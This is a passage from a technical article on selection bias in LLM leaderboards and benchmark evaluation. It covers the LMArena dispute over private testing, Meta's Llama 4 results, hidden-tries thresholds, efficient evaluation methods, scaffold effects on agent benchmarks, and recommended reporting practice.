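They also tested the effect of private submissions directly. Two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

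LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the intervals for the identical copies overlap. A gap of 17 points is unremarkable. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so two identical copies would typically differ by about 12. But a company that publishes the higher of two such scores still overstates its model's score by about 6 points on average.

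The larger dispute was over a simulation. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text of their revised paper. LMArena ran its own simulation using real Arena data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, the original simulation mixed real differences between versions with luck in their scores. LMArena simulated identical versions, so its 11 points are all luck. That figure is plausible, because a score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical versions would therefore score about 14 points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points would have to come mostly from real differences between versions.

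LMArena argues that real differences between versions are no problem, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a fair reply to a charge of selection bias but a less convincing defence of the ranking, because a company that can test 27 versions on the Arena's users has an advantage over one that submits a single version. LMArena says any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs.

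LMArena also argues that the bias fades as new users vote. It fades more slowly when more votes came before the choice. If a company chooses a version after 3,000 votes and the score then pools those with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the bias remains, so an 11-point bias falls to 6.6 points. Using only votes cast after the choice would remove the bias at once.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several versions privately and withdraw them. If a company releases a model it has tested anonymously, the score is preliminary until the model receives enough fresh votes. The fresh votes address luck in the choice of version, but the policy does not require companies to publish how many versions they tried.

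The version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was also not the one people could download. Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's response that Meta should have made this clearer. The standard version did much worse when it was added to the leaderboard. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Correcting for selection could not have fixed this, because the published scores did not all come from one available model.

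### How many hidden tries can a lead survive?

A benchmark with fixed items gets no fresh votes, so the bias from hidden tries stays in the score. A reader can't subtract it without knowing how many versions the company tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate the largest number of hidden tries under which a published lead would still hold. This resembles Rosenthal's "file drawer" number from psychology, which is how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published finding.

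They consider a company that privately tests k versions of a model and publishes the best, which then appears on a leaderboard above a rival from another company. Let ρ_w be the correlation between the scores of two versions, and ρ_b the correlation between a version's score and the rival's. In units of the standard error, the score of version v is

true score + √ρ_b × (luck of all models) + √(ρ_w − ρ_b) × (luck of the family) + √(1 − ρ_w) × (luck of v)

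and the rival's score is

true score + √ρ_b × (luck of all models) + √(1 − ρ_b) × (luck of the rival)

Each kind of luck is again an independent standard normal draw. Subtracting the rival's score cancels the luck shared by all models. This leaves G, the family's luck minus the rival's, which affects every version's lead equally, and a part specific to each version. G has a variance of 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b.

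The question is whether luck alone could produce the published lead. Luck has the best chance of doing so, without any version truly beating the rival, when every version is exactly as good as the rival. Holding G fixed and then averaging over it, as in the earlier coverage formula for similar configurations, gives the probability that the best lead exceeds m:

P(lead > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w))^k]

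The claim passes if this probability is at most 5%. Yang and Chen divide each lead by its standard error, √(2(1 − ρ_b)), to compare leads across benchmarks. A single version needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors to pass. The table shows the lead that the best of 27 versions needs when ρ_b is 0.5.

| Correlation between versions | Lead needed, in standard errors | Effective number of tries |
|---|---|---|
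| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

On the 500-item benchmark at 60% accuracy, the standard error of the lead is 2.2 points when ρ_b is 0.5. The required lead is then 3.6 points for a single version and 5.9 for the best of 27 at a correlation of 0.56. With a Bonferroni correction, the required lead for the best of 27 would be 6.4 points.

Yang and Chen's effective number is the number of independent tries that would require the same lead. It is larger than the number that would give the same average bias (about seven for 27 versions at a correlation of 0.56), because the required lead, like coverage, depends on rare, extreme results, and luck shared by all the versions contributes to those.

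Solving the formula for k instead of m gives a curve for each published lead. The curve shows the largest number of hidden tries at which the lead still passes, for any assumed correlation between versions. The top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard led its rival by 2.61 standard errors, and the table shows the curve for that lead.

| Assumed correlation between versions | Hidden tries survived | Allowing for errors in the estimates |
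|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The middle column applies if the lead's standard error and the correlation with the rival are known. In practice Yang and Chen estimate both from the published winner's results, and choosing the winner can distort those estimates too. Allowing for this distortion, as in the last column, roughly halves the number of tries at the lower correlations.

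The assumed correlation has to be the lowest between any two versions, not the average. A family of 20 near-copies and one very different version has a high average correlation, but the different version still adds a second good chance of a high score by luck. Yang and Chen prove that using the lowest correlation in the family is safe if the versions have equal standard errors and are equally similar to the rival, and they extend the method to cases where these differ within stated limits.

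When a claim passes, we can conclude that at least one of the company's versions is truly better than the rival, though not necessarily the published one. The same threshold also ensures that the overall chance of endorsing a published model that isn't better is at most 5%. Unlike a selection-conditional interval, it gives no separate guarantee for each possible winner.

### The correlation of which score?

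On many leaderboards, correlating two models' right and wrong answers over all items gives the wrong measure of their similarity. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 items, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The typical correlation between two versions was about 0.90 across all items, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores.

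The leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight however many items it has, so the luck in the combined score comes mostly from the smallest benchmark. With G equally weighted benchmarks, each contributes

(variance of one item's result) / (G² × number of items)

to the variance of the combined score. GSM8K has about a tenth as many items as MMLU, so it contributes roughly ten times the variance. In this family, it had 8.6% of the items and 91% of the variance. The versions' results had a correlation of 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. Weighting these by their shares of the variance gives about 0.45, close to the measured 0.46.

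Pooling the items also adds correlation that isn't due to luck. If every version does better on MMLU than on GSM8K, their results are correlated across the pooled items for that reason alone. This difference in difficulty is the same whichever items each benchmark happens to include, so it doesn't affect which version scores highest by luck.

Using the wrong correlation can change the verdict. For the best of 27 versions and a ρ_b of 0.5, the required lead is 2.2 standard errors if the correlation is 0.90 and about 2.7 if it is 0.46. A lead of 2.5 standard errors would pass with the pooled correlation of 0.90 but fail with the correct one of 0.46.

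The right correlation also depends on what counts as a fresh test. The 0.46 figure assumes new questions on the same 57 MMLU subjects. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects, which let the mix of subjects change too, the correlation rose to 0.92 and MMLU's share of the variance rose from 9% to 87%. Some subjects are hard for all five versions, so a change in the mix moves all five scores together.

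Resampling subjects instead of items does not make a lead easier to defend, because a change in subjects also moves the rival's score. For the top model on the leaderboard, the correlation between its score and its rival's rose from 0.57 to 0.76. With 27 undisclosed tries, the versions' scores would need a correlation of at least 0.69 for the lead to pass when items are resampled, and at least 0.86 when subjects are.

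How similar the configurations are also depends on the training method. Yang and Chen trained 20 versions each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The typical correlation between versions on the combined score was 0.52 to 0.58. It was 0.81 for ten versions trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. These versions had changed less from the original model. Among 12 families of related models on the public leaderboard, the average correlation within a family ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.57. All of these models are public or were trained by Yang and Chen, so a company's private versions could be more or less alike.

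### An audit of 394 leaderboard claims

Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 395 models and 28,659 items from six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that a model is better than the next model below it from a different organisation. Only three passed even the ordinary test, which assumes no hidden tries. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, a tenth of what that test requires.

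This result mainly concerns models with adjacent ranks. On a leaderboard with hundreds of models, adjacent scores are bound to be close, while a comparison between the 1st and the 200th would usually pass. The audit agrees with *The Leaderboard Lottery* that small differences in rank on such a leaderboard mean very little, whether or not anyone tested in private.

For the three claims that passed, Yang and Chen assumed 27 hidden tries and a correlation of at least 0.56:

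- The top model's lead of 2.61 standard errors no longer passed. It would pass with five hidden tries, even after allowing for errors in the estimates, but not with 20.
- The second model's lead of 3.26 standard errors was outside the range of the formula, because its results had a correlation of 0.87 with its rival's. It did pass a Bonferroni correction.
- The third model's lead of 1.81 standard errors failed with as few as three hidden tries.

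On the leaderboard's second version, by contrast, the fourth-ranked model led its rival by 3.01 standard errors and passed under every adjustment for 27 hidden tries. Hidden selection therefore changes the result only for a few moderate leads, because most leads are too small to pass even without an adjustment and a few are large enough to pass with one.

The audit is not evidence that any of these companies tested models in private. The figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on a different platform, Chatbot Arena. It is high but not absurd for the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the average organisation publicly submitted six models and 3.2% of organisations submitted at least 27. If a claim fails, luck could explain the higher-ranked model's lead under the stated assumptions, but that model may still be better.

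A pass also depends on the company having fixed its list of versions before it saw any benchmark results, as a simultaneous interval does. Yang and Chen had no private records, so they could not check this for any claim. They suggest that leaderboard operators ask companies for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the list, since the number alone would not show that the list was fixed in advance.

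Similarity between versions does little to reduce the inflation on Chatbot Arena, because each model answers different users' questions, and without shared items their chance errors are not correlated. In 135,632 public votes, Yang and Chen found correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for pairs of models from the same company. Twenty-seven private versions would therefore inflate the best score about as much as 27 independent ones. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten in their analysis, but its lead over its rival was only 1.0 standard errors, too small to be statistically significant even if Meta had tested a single version.

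## Is the adjustment practical for a large evaluation suite?

The re-selection bootstrap takes little computing, but it needs a full score matrix, with every configuration's score on every item. Suppose a suite has 10,000 items and the evaluator tries 200 configurations. For each resample, the computer multiplies every score by the number of times its item was drawn, then adds up the results for each configuration. That takes 2 million multiply-adds, so 2,000 resamples take 4 billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. A double bootstrap with 1,000 outer and 100 inner resamples takes minutes.

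Filling the matrix takes 2 million scored runs, which would cost $20,000 at one cent per run. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) reports that testing 205 prompts on 784 school mathematics problems took 78 hours on a graphics processor, even with a small model. Evaluating agents costs far more. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites a cost of up to $2,829 for one evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. At that price, testing 200 configurations would cost more than half a million dollars.

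The correction takes almost no extra work if an evaluator has already run every configuration on every item, but few people with a large suite want to do that.

### Dropping weak configurations early

The obvious way to run fewer tests is to stop testing a configuration once it looks weak. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tool for choosing the models inside an agent, and several of its search methods automatically eliminate weak combinations as results come in. This leaves gaps in the matrix, and their locations depend on the scores.

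Suppose an evaluator runs each configuration on 100 items, drops it if it scores below 60%, and otherwise runs it on 400 more. A configuration with a true accuracy of 60% has an even chance of passing the cutoff. When it fails, its recorded score averages 56.1%. When it passes, its score averages 60.8%, because the 400 extra items dilute the lucky result on the first 100. The overall average is 58.4%, which is 1.6 points too low.

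Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for this bias:

bias = −Cov(score, number of items) / E[number of items]

Here Cov is the covariance between a configuration's recorded score and the number of items it ran on. If the search runs configurations with good early results on more items, the covariance is positive and the recorded score is too low on average. But Shin and colleagues also prove that stopping the search when a score looks good, or picking the top scorer at the end, pushes the bias upwards, so the net bias of the reported score can go either way. The direction is clearer for the dropped configurations alone, as *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows that the average score is too low among the candidates a sequential test discards.

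The gaps also prevent the bootstrap from repeating the search. In some resamples, a dropped configuration would have passed the 60% cut-off and gone on to the other 400 items, but the matrix has no results for it on those items. Scoring each configuration on the results it does have doesn't solve this, because resampled scores vary more than twice as much with 100 results as with 500. A configuration with only 100 would therefore win some resamples through noise alone.

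A simple remedy is to drop configurations using one set of items and score the survivors on another. In the suite with 10,000 items, the evaluator could run all 200 configurations on 1,000 items, keep the best 20, and run those on the other 9,000. This takes 380,000 runs, or 19% of the full matrix. Because the 9,000 items weren't used to choose the 20 survivors, they give a complete and unbiased score matrix for those configurations. The re-selection bootstrap then works on this smaller matrix, as does a simultaneous interval for 20 configurations. The bootstrap's target becomes the search average for this particular shortlist.

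### Can a statistical model fill the gaps?

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval, which estimates how a model's score varies across a large set of prompts while running less than 5% of the matrix. It spreads the runs evenly over prompts and items, then fits a model borrowed from educational testing. In the simplest version, the chance that prompt i gets item j right is

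σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

where θᵢ is the quality of the prompt, βⱼ is the difficulty of the item, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. More advanced versions predict θᵢ from features of the prompt's text. PromptEval then averages each prompt's observed results and predicted chances.

On MMLU, this method accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompts with only as many runs as it takes to test two prompts in full. For most versions of the method, 200 runs per task were enough to estimate the median prompt's score. Estimating the scores of the best and worst prompts took more runs.

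PromptEval estimates each prompt's average score on the benchmark's own items, so it cannot correct for selection. Even perfect estimates would match the scores from running every prompt on every item, and the highest of those scores would still be inflated by luck in which items the benchmark includes.

A bootstrap of the filled-in matrix wouldn't detect that inflation either. In the simplest version of the model, a prompt with a higher θ has a better predicted chance on every item. If we replaced the whole matrix with predictions, the same prompt would score highest in every resample, and the bootstrap would show no selection bias. Real prompts each suit some items better than others, and the predictions smooth away those differences. Drawing random right and wrong answers from the predicted chances would restore some random variation, but the amount would depend on the model's assumptions,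 not on the data.

### Finding the best configuration with a bandit

A multi-armed bandit algorithm decides, after each batch of results, which configuration to test next. Zhou and colleagues use one called UCB-E, which picks the configuration with the highest value of

observed score + √(a/n)

where n is the number of items that configuration has run on so far, and a controls how much the algorithm explores. A configuration with few results gets a large bonus, so the algorithm doesn't abandon it too soon. A second version also predicts missing results from patterns in the matrix.

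Zhou and colleagues report that these algorithms find the top configuration with 5% to 15% of the usual resources. The share rose with the difficulty of the problem, from just under 5% of the matrix for a set of models with one clear leader to more than 20% for 205 prompts with similar scores. They counted a choice as correct if its score was within a small margin of the top score or not significantly different from it.

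Like PromptEval, the bandit is designed to find the configuration that would have scored highest if the full matrix had been run. The scores it collects during the search have the biases that Shin and colleagues describe, but that doesn't matter if the evaluator scores the chosen configuration on fresh items. In the suite above, a bandit might use 100,000 to 300,000 runs instead of 2 million, and scoring its choice to within 2 points would take about 2,300 more.

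### Newer methods

Tolochinsky and colleagues found that trusting predicted results can be worse than not using them. They compared three algorithms on sets of 1,000 models from public leaderboards. The one that treated predictions as real results identified the best model least often, behind ordinary UCB-E, which uses no predictions. Their own method, PULSE, corrects for errors in the predictions. It adds up the observed results and the predictions for unseen items, then runs one unseen item chosen at random. It scales up the prediction error on that item to cover all the unseen items and corrects the total by that amount. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E to identify the best model 95% of the time.

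PULSE also provides confidence intervals that account for adaptive testing. They cover one model's average score on the fixed benchmark, and the theorem behind them applies to a model chosen in advance. An interval for the winner's score on new items would still have to account for the selection of the best configuration and for chance in which items were sampled.

Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, account for the price of each configuration and add a rule for when to stop. Their method often found a configuration about as good as the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of the full matrix. They judged "best" by averages on the whole benchmark, and note that even a complete matrix does not reveal the true score.

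Other recent work makes intervals cheaper for a single model or configuration:

- Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, choose informative questions using past results from other models. They match the width of a random sample's interval with up to five times fewer questions.
- *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds intervals that stay valid if the evaluator checks them after every question and stops when they are narrow enough.
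- *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed budget among repeated runs of the same tasks. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 outputs per configuration, its intervals were narrower than those from equal division in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 31%.

None of these three corrects for choosing the best of many. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) comes closest to a direct correction for bandits, deriving a formula for the bias of average scores under some common algorithms. Such a formula could lead to a separate correction for each algorithm.

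### A separate winner on each benchmark

Evaluators often report an average over the benchmarks in a suite. It matters a great deal whether they choose one configuration for the whole suite or a separate one for each benchmark.

Suppose there are G benchmarks of equal size, and a single configuration's score on each has a standard error of s. The evaluator tries K tied configurations, with correlation r, and picks a separate winner on each benchmark. Every winning score is too high by s × √(1 − r) × a(K) on average, so their average is too high by the same amount. But the standard error of the average is only s/√G, because independent luck on different benchmarks partly cancels. Dividing one by the other gives

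bias / standard error = √G × √(1 − r) × a(K)

If the evaluator instead picks the configuration with the highest average over the suite, luck partly averages out before the choice. The bias is then (s/√G) × √(1 − r) × a(K), so the ratio no longer includes the factor √G.

The table shows the bias of the average for 10 tied configurations and 20 benchmarks, each with 500 items and an accuracy of 60%.

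| | r = 0 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate winner on each benchmark | 3.4 points (6.9 standard errors) | 1.5 points (3.1 standard errors) |
| One winner for the suite | 0.8 points (1.5 standard errors) | 0.3 points (0.7 standard errors) |

At r = 0.8, an ordinary 95% interval for the average has about 91% coverage when the evaluator chooses one configuration for the whole suite, but about 12% when the evaluator chooses the best configuration separately for each benchmark. The second search is much larger, because choosing among 10 configurations on each of 20 benchmarks amounts to choosing among 10²⁰ combinations.

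Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 models on MMLU with 100 prompts, and their results show why choosing a separate prompt for each subject can be tempting. The gap between a model's best and worst prompts was relatively small when averaged over all 57 subjects, but typically around 10 points within a single subject. Much of that 10-point gap could be luck, because an average subject has only about 250 questions. With that many questions, 100 equally good prompts whose scores had a correlation of 0.8 would produce a gap of about 7 points by chance. The prompts' rankings also agreed only weakly between subjects, which could reflect either luck or prompts that suit particular subjects.

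Small errors in a correction also matter more for a suite. The bootstrap that subtracts optimism leaves about 29% of the bias when configurations are tied. With 10 independent configurations, that is 0.45 standard errors on one benchmark but 2.0 on the average of 20 benchmarks, which is enough to make the interval unreliable. The out-of-bag version doesn't have this error when configurations are tied. But in the example with accuracies of 62%, 60% and 58%, it was 0.3 points too low, which is 0.6 standard errors on the average of 20 such benchmarks.

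Splitting the items works better for a large suite than for a single benchmark. If the evaluator chooses the configuration on half of each benchmark's items and scores it on the other half, the margin is 6.1 points for each benchmark but 1.4 points for the average of 20 benchmarks. Using every item would reduce the average's margin to 1.0 points, but the interval would then depend on the correction for selection being almost exactly right.

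### Agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks tend to have few tasks, and each run can cost dollars rather than cents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many models as agents. The runs covered 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. Each benchmark had between 33 and 307 tasks and used only two or three scaffolds.

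With 50 tasks and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 6.9 points. If two scaffolds are equally accurate and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, picking the higher-scoring one adds 2.8 points of bias. The bias is 2.1 points if one scaffold is truly 5 points better, and less than 0.1 if it is 20 points better. How much the correction matters therefore depends on how much the scaffolds really differ.

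Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested this on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran three models in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds, and each combination attempted the same 15 retail tasks once. The table gives the success rates.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 73% | 67% | 67% |
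| Few-shot | 73% | 53% | 60% |
| Act | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| ReAct | 53% | 47% | 40% |

Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points and the other two models' by 20. These differences are weaker evidence of a scaffold effect than their size suggests, because with 15 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, chance alone would put about 18 points between the best and worst of four equally good scaffolds. When the researchers reran one model in the same scaffold, its score went from 73% to 87%. None of their tests comparing a model's best and worst scaffolds found a significant difference, and they present the results only as estimates.

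ReAct came last for all three models. If scaffolds made no difference and chance affected each model's results independently, that would happen about one time in 16. This pattern suggests a real effect but doesn't establish one, especially since the models faced the same tasks.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment on software engineering. They ran three models in three scaffolds (which they call harnesses) on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The minimal scaffold had no way to recover from errors. The improved one compressed the model's context and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to earlier states.

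| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each scaffold had a different leading model. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, but much of that difference comes from the design, since the researchers picked models with similar leaderboard scores and built scaffolds of increasing quality. With 100 tasks, luck could also explain many of the changes in the models' order. Better evidence that the scaffold matters is that all three models improved steadily from the minimal scaffold to the full one.

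The same paper cites much larger gaps from HAL. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a specialised scaffold and 34% in a general one. This gap is far larger than luck would produce when choosing between two scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues' analysis points the same way. They measured reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between whatever the evaluator wants to rank. For ranking particular combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on the nine benchmarks. For ranking the models themselves, whichever scaffold they run in, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. In a simplified form, their formula for ranking models is

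reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + R/(nk))

where M is the variance between models, T is the variance from models suiting different tasks, S is the variance from models suiting different scaffolds, and R is what remains. The benchmark has n tasks and k scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by n, so S/k stays. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability would rise by at most 0.10 on any of the benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would go from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on so few scaffolds.

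High reliability for combinations means the gaps between them are mostly real. Picking the better of two very different scaffolds therefore causes less selection bias than picking among rewordings of a prompt. But the reliability figure describes a whole leaderboard, from weak systems to strong ones, so the top two can still be close.

For ranking models, Hardy and colleagues recommend running a few tasks from many benchmarks. They estimate that about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give a reliability of 0.71 for around $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. This design would work poorly for an evaluator who also picks the best scaffold on each benchmark. With 14 tasks per benchmark and three equally good scaffolds whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, the average over the nine benchmarks would be about 8 points too high.

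### How evaluators choose and report configurations

METR's 2024 guidance was to give a model the best available scaffolding, while HAL uses a small set of scaffolds and tests many models in more than one. On GAIA, Hardy and colleagues' data have 21 models and 34 combinations of model and scaffold, with 13 models tested in two scaffolds and eight in one. A ranking by each model's best result would favour the 13, because they had two chances at a high score.

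According to Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, HAL also left out τ-bench's few-shot scaffold because its worked examples overlapped with the test tasks. A scaffold that leaks answers will tend to score highest, and correcting for luck in picking the top scorer won't remove that advantage.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues say that published agent scores rarely come with a description of the scaffold. They propose either running every model in one specified scaffold or testing several models in several scaffolds and reporting the whole grid. They also propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings, including tools, context, scheduling and verification. The card describes the scaffold behind the published score, but none of the headings covers how many other scaffolds the evaluator tried. The reporting standard discussed earlier for chemical and biological tests has the same gap.

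Research on prompt tuning offers a better approach. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) generates about 10 prompts, chooses the one that wins most often in 20 bootstrap resamples of 30 items, and scores it on 500 other items. Resampling adds no new information about the prompts, so it is unlikely to make the choice much more reliable than picking the prompt with the highest score on the 30 items. But scoring the chosen prompt on separate items keeps luck in the choice from inflating the reported accuracy.

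### A procedure for evaluators

Most of the work comes before the results, because an evaluator can't reconstruct a missing log or make a used item fresh again.

1. Write down which true score the report will give, the rule for choosing the winner, and whether the choice is for the whole suite or for each benchmark. Set aside scoring items if the search will be adaptive.
2. Log every configuration in full, including discarded ones. For each run, record the item, the attempt, the result and the cost. Also record the order in which people wrote the configurations, which items they had seen by then, and which items belong together.
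3. Estimate the bias. With a full matrix, this is the winner's observed score minus the bootstrap's mean out-of-bag score.
4. Ignore the adjustment if the evaluator fixed the configuration in advance, or if the estimated bias is less than a quarter of the standard error of the number being reported. A bias of that size lowers the coverage of a 95% interval only to about 94%. Two tied prompts with a correlation of 0.8 are right at this limit.
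5. Use the re-selection bootstrap if the list of configurations was fixed, the matrix is complete and the report is about the search as a whole. If it is about the one configuration that people will use, a hybrid interval is better, or a simultaneous one if only the winner's results survive.
6. Pay for fresh items if the search was adaptive, if the matrix has gaps that depend on the scores, or if there is a separate winner on each of many benchmarks. Fresh items are also worth buying when a decision depends on a few points.

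For the suite average in step 4, the evaluator should use the standard error of the average, because a bias small enough to ignore on every benchmark can be several times too large to ignore in the average.

The report should give the number of configurations tried, the rule for choosing among them, the observed and corrected scores, and the interval with a statement of what it covers. It should also give the score of a default configuration, so readers can see how much the search raised the score. Publishing the score matrix lets other people check the correction or use a different one. The file would be about 250 kilobytes for 2 million right-or-wrong results.

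### The procedure applied to one suite

Suppose an evaluator has 16 question-answering benchmarks with 500 items each, and one agent benchmark with 50 tasks. The evaluator also has 50 prompts for the questions and three scaffolds for the agent tasks. Answering a question costs one cent and an agent run costs $5. The prompts have accuracies near 60% and a correlation of 0.8. Users will run the model with a single prompt.

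The table compares three plans for the questions, assuming that the prompts are tied.

| Plan | Cost | Bias of the average before correction | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the suite, using every item to choose and score | $4,000 | 0.6 points | ±1.1 points |
| One prompt per benchmark, using every item to choose and score | $4,000 | 2.2 points | ±1.1 points |
| One prompt for the suite, using 100 items per benchmark to choose and 400 to score | $864 | none | ±1.2 points |

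The last plan is the best. It runs all 50 prompts on 1,600 items, then runs only the winner on the other 6,400. It needs about a fifth as much computation as the others, its margin is almost as small, and the evaluator may rewrite prompts freely while looking at the 1,600 items. The drawback is a slightly worse choice of prompt. If the prompts' true averages over the suite have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will be about 0.2 points worse than one chosen on all 8,000 items.

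An evaluator who fixed the list of prompts beforehand and has already run everything has no reason to discard the results. The estimated bias of 0.6 points is about one standard error, which is too large to ignore. The re-selection bootstrap would remove this bias and give a margin of about 1.4 points.

Running the three scaffolds on the 50 agent tasks costs $750. Suppose they score 62%, 48% and 44%, with a correlation of 0.5. Because the winner leads by 14 points, a selection-conditional interval is nearly the same as the ordinary one, which runs from about 49% to 75%. The small number of tasks is a bigger problem here than selection. If the evaluator can get 150 new tasks, running the winner on them costs another $750 and gives a margin of error of about 8 points.

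The report would then state that the evaluator tried 50 prompts, chose one using 1,600 items and scored it once on 6,400 others. For the agent benchmark, it would give all three scaffolds' scores, since a reader who uses a different scaffold may get a result closer to 44% than to 62%.
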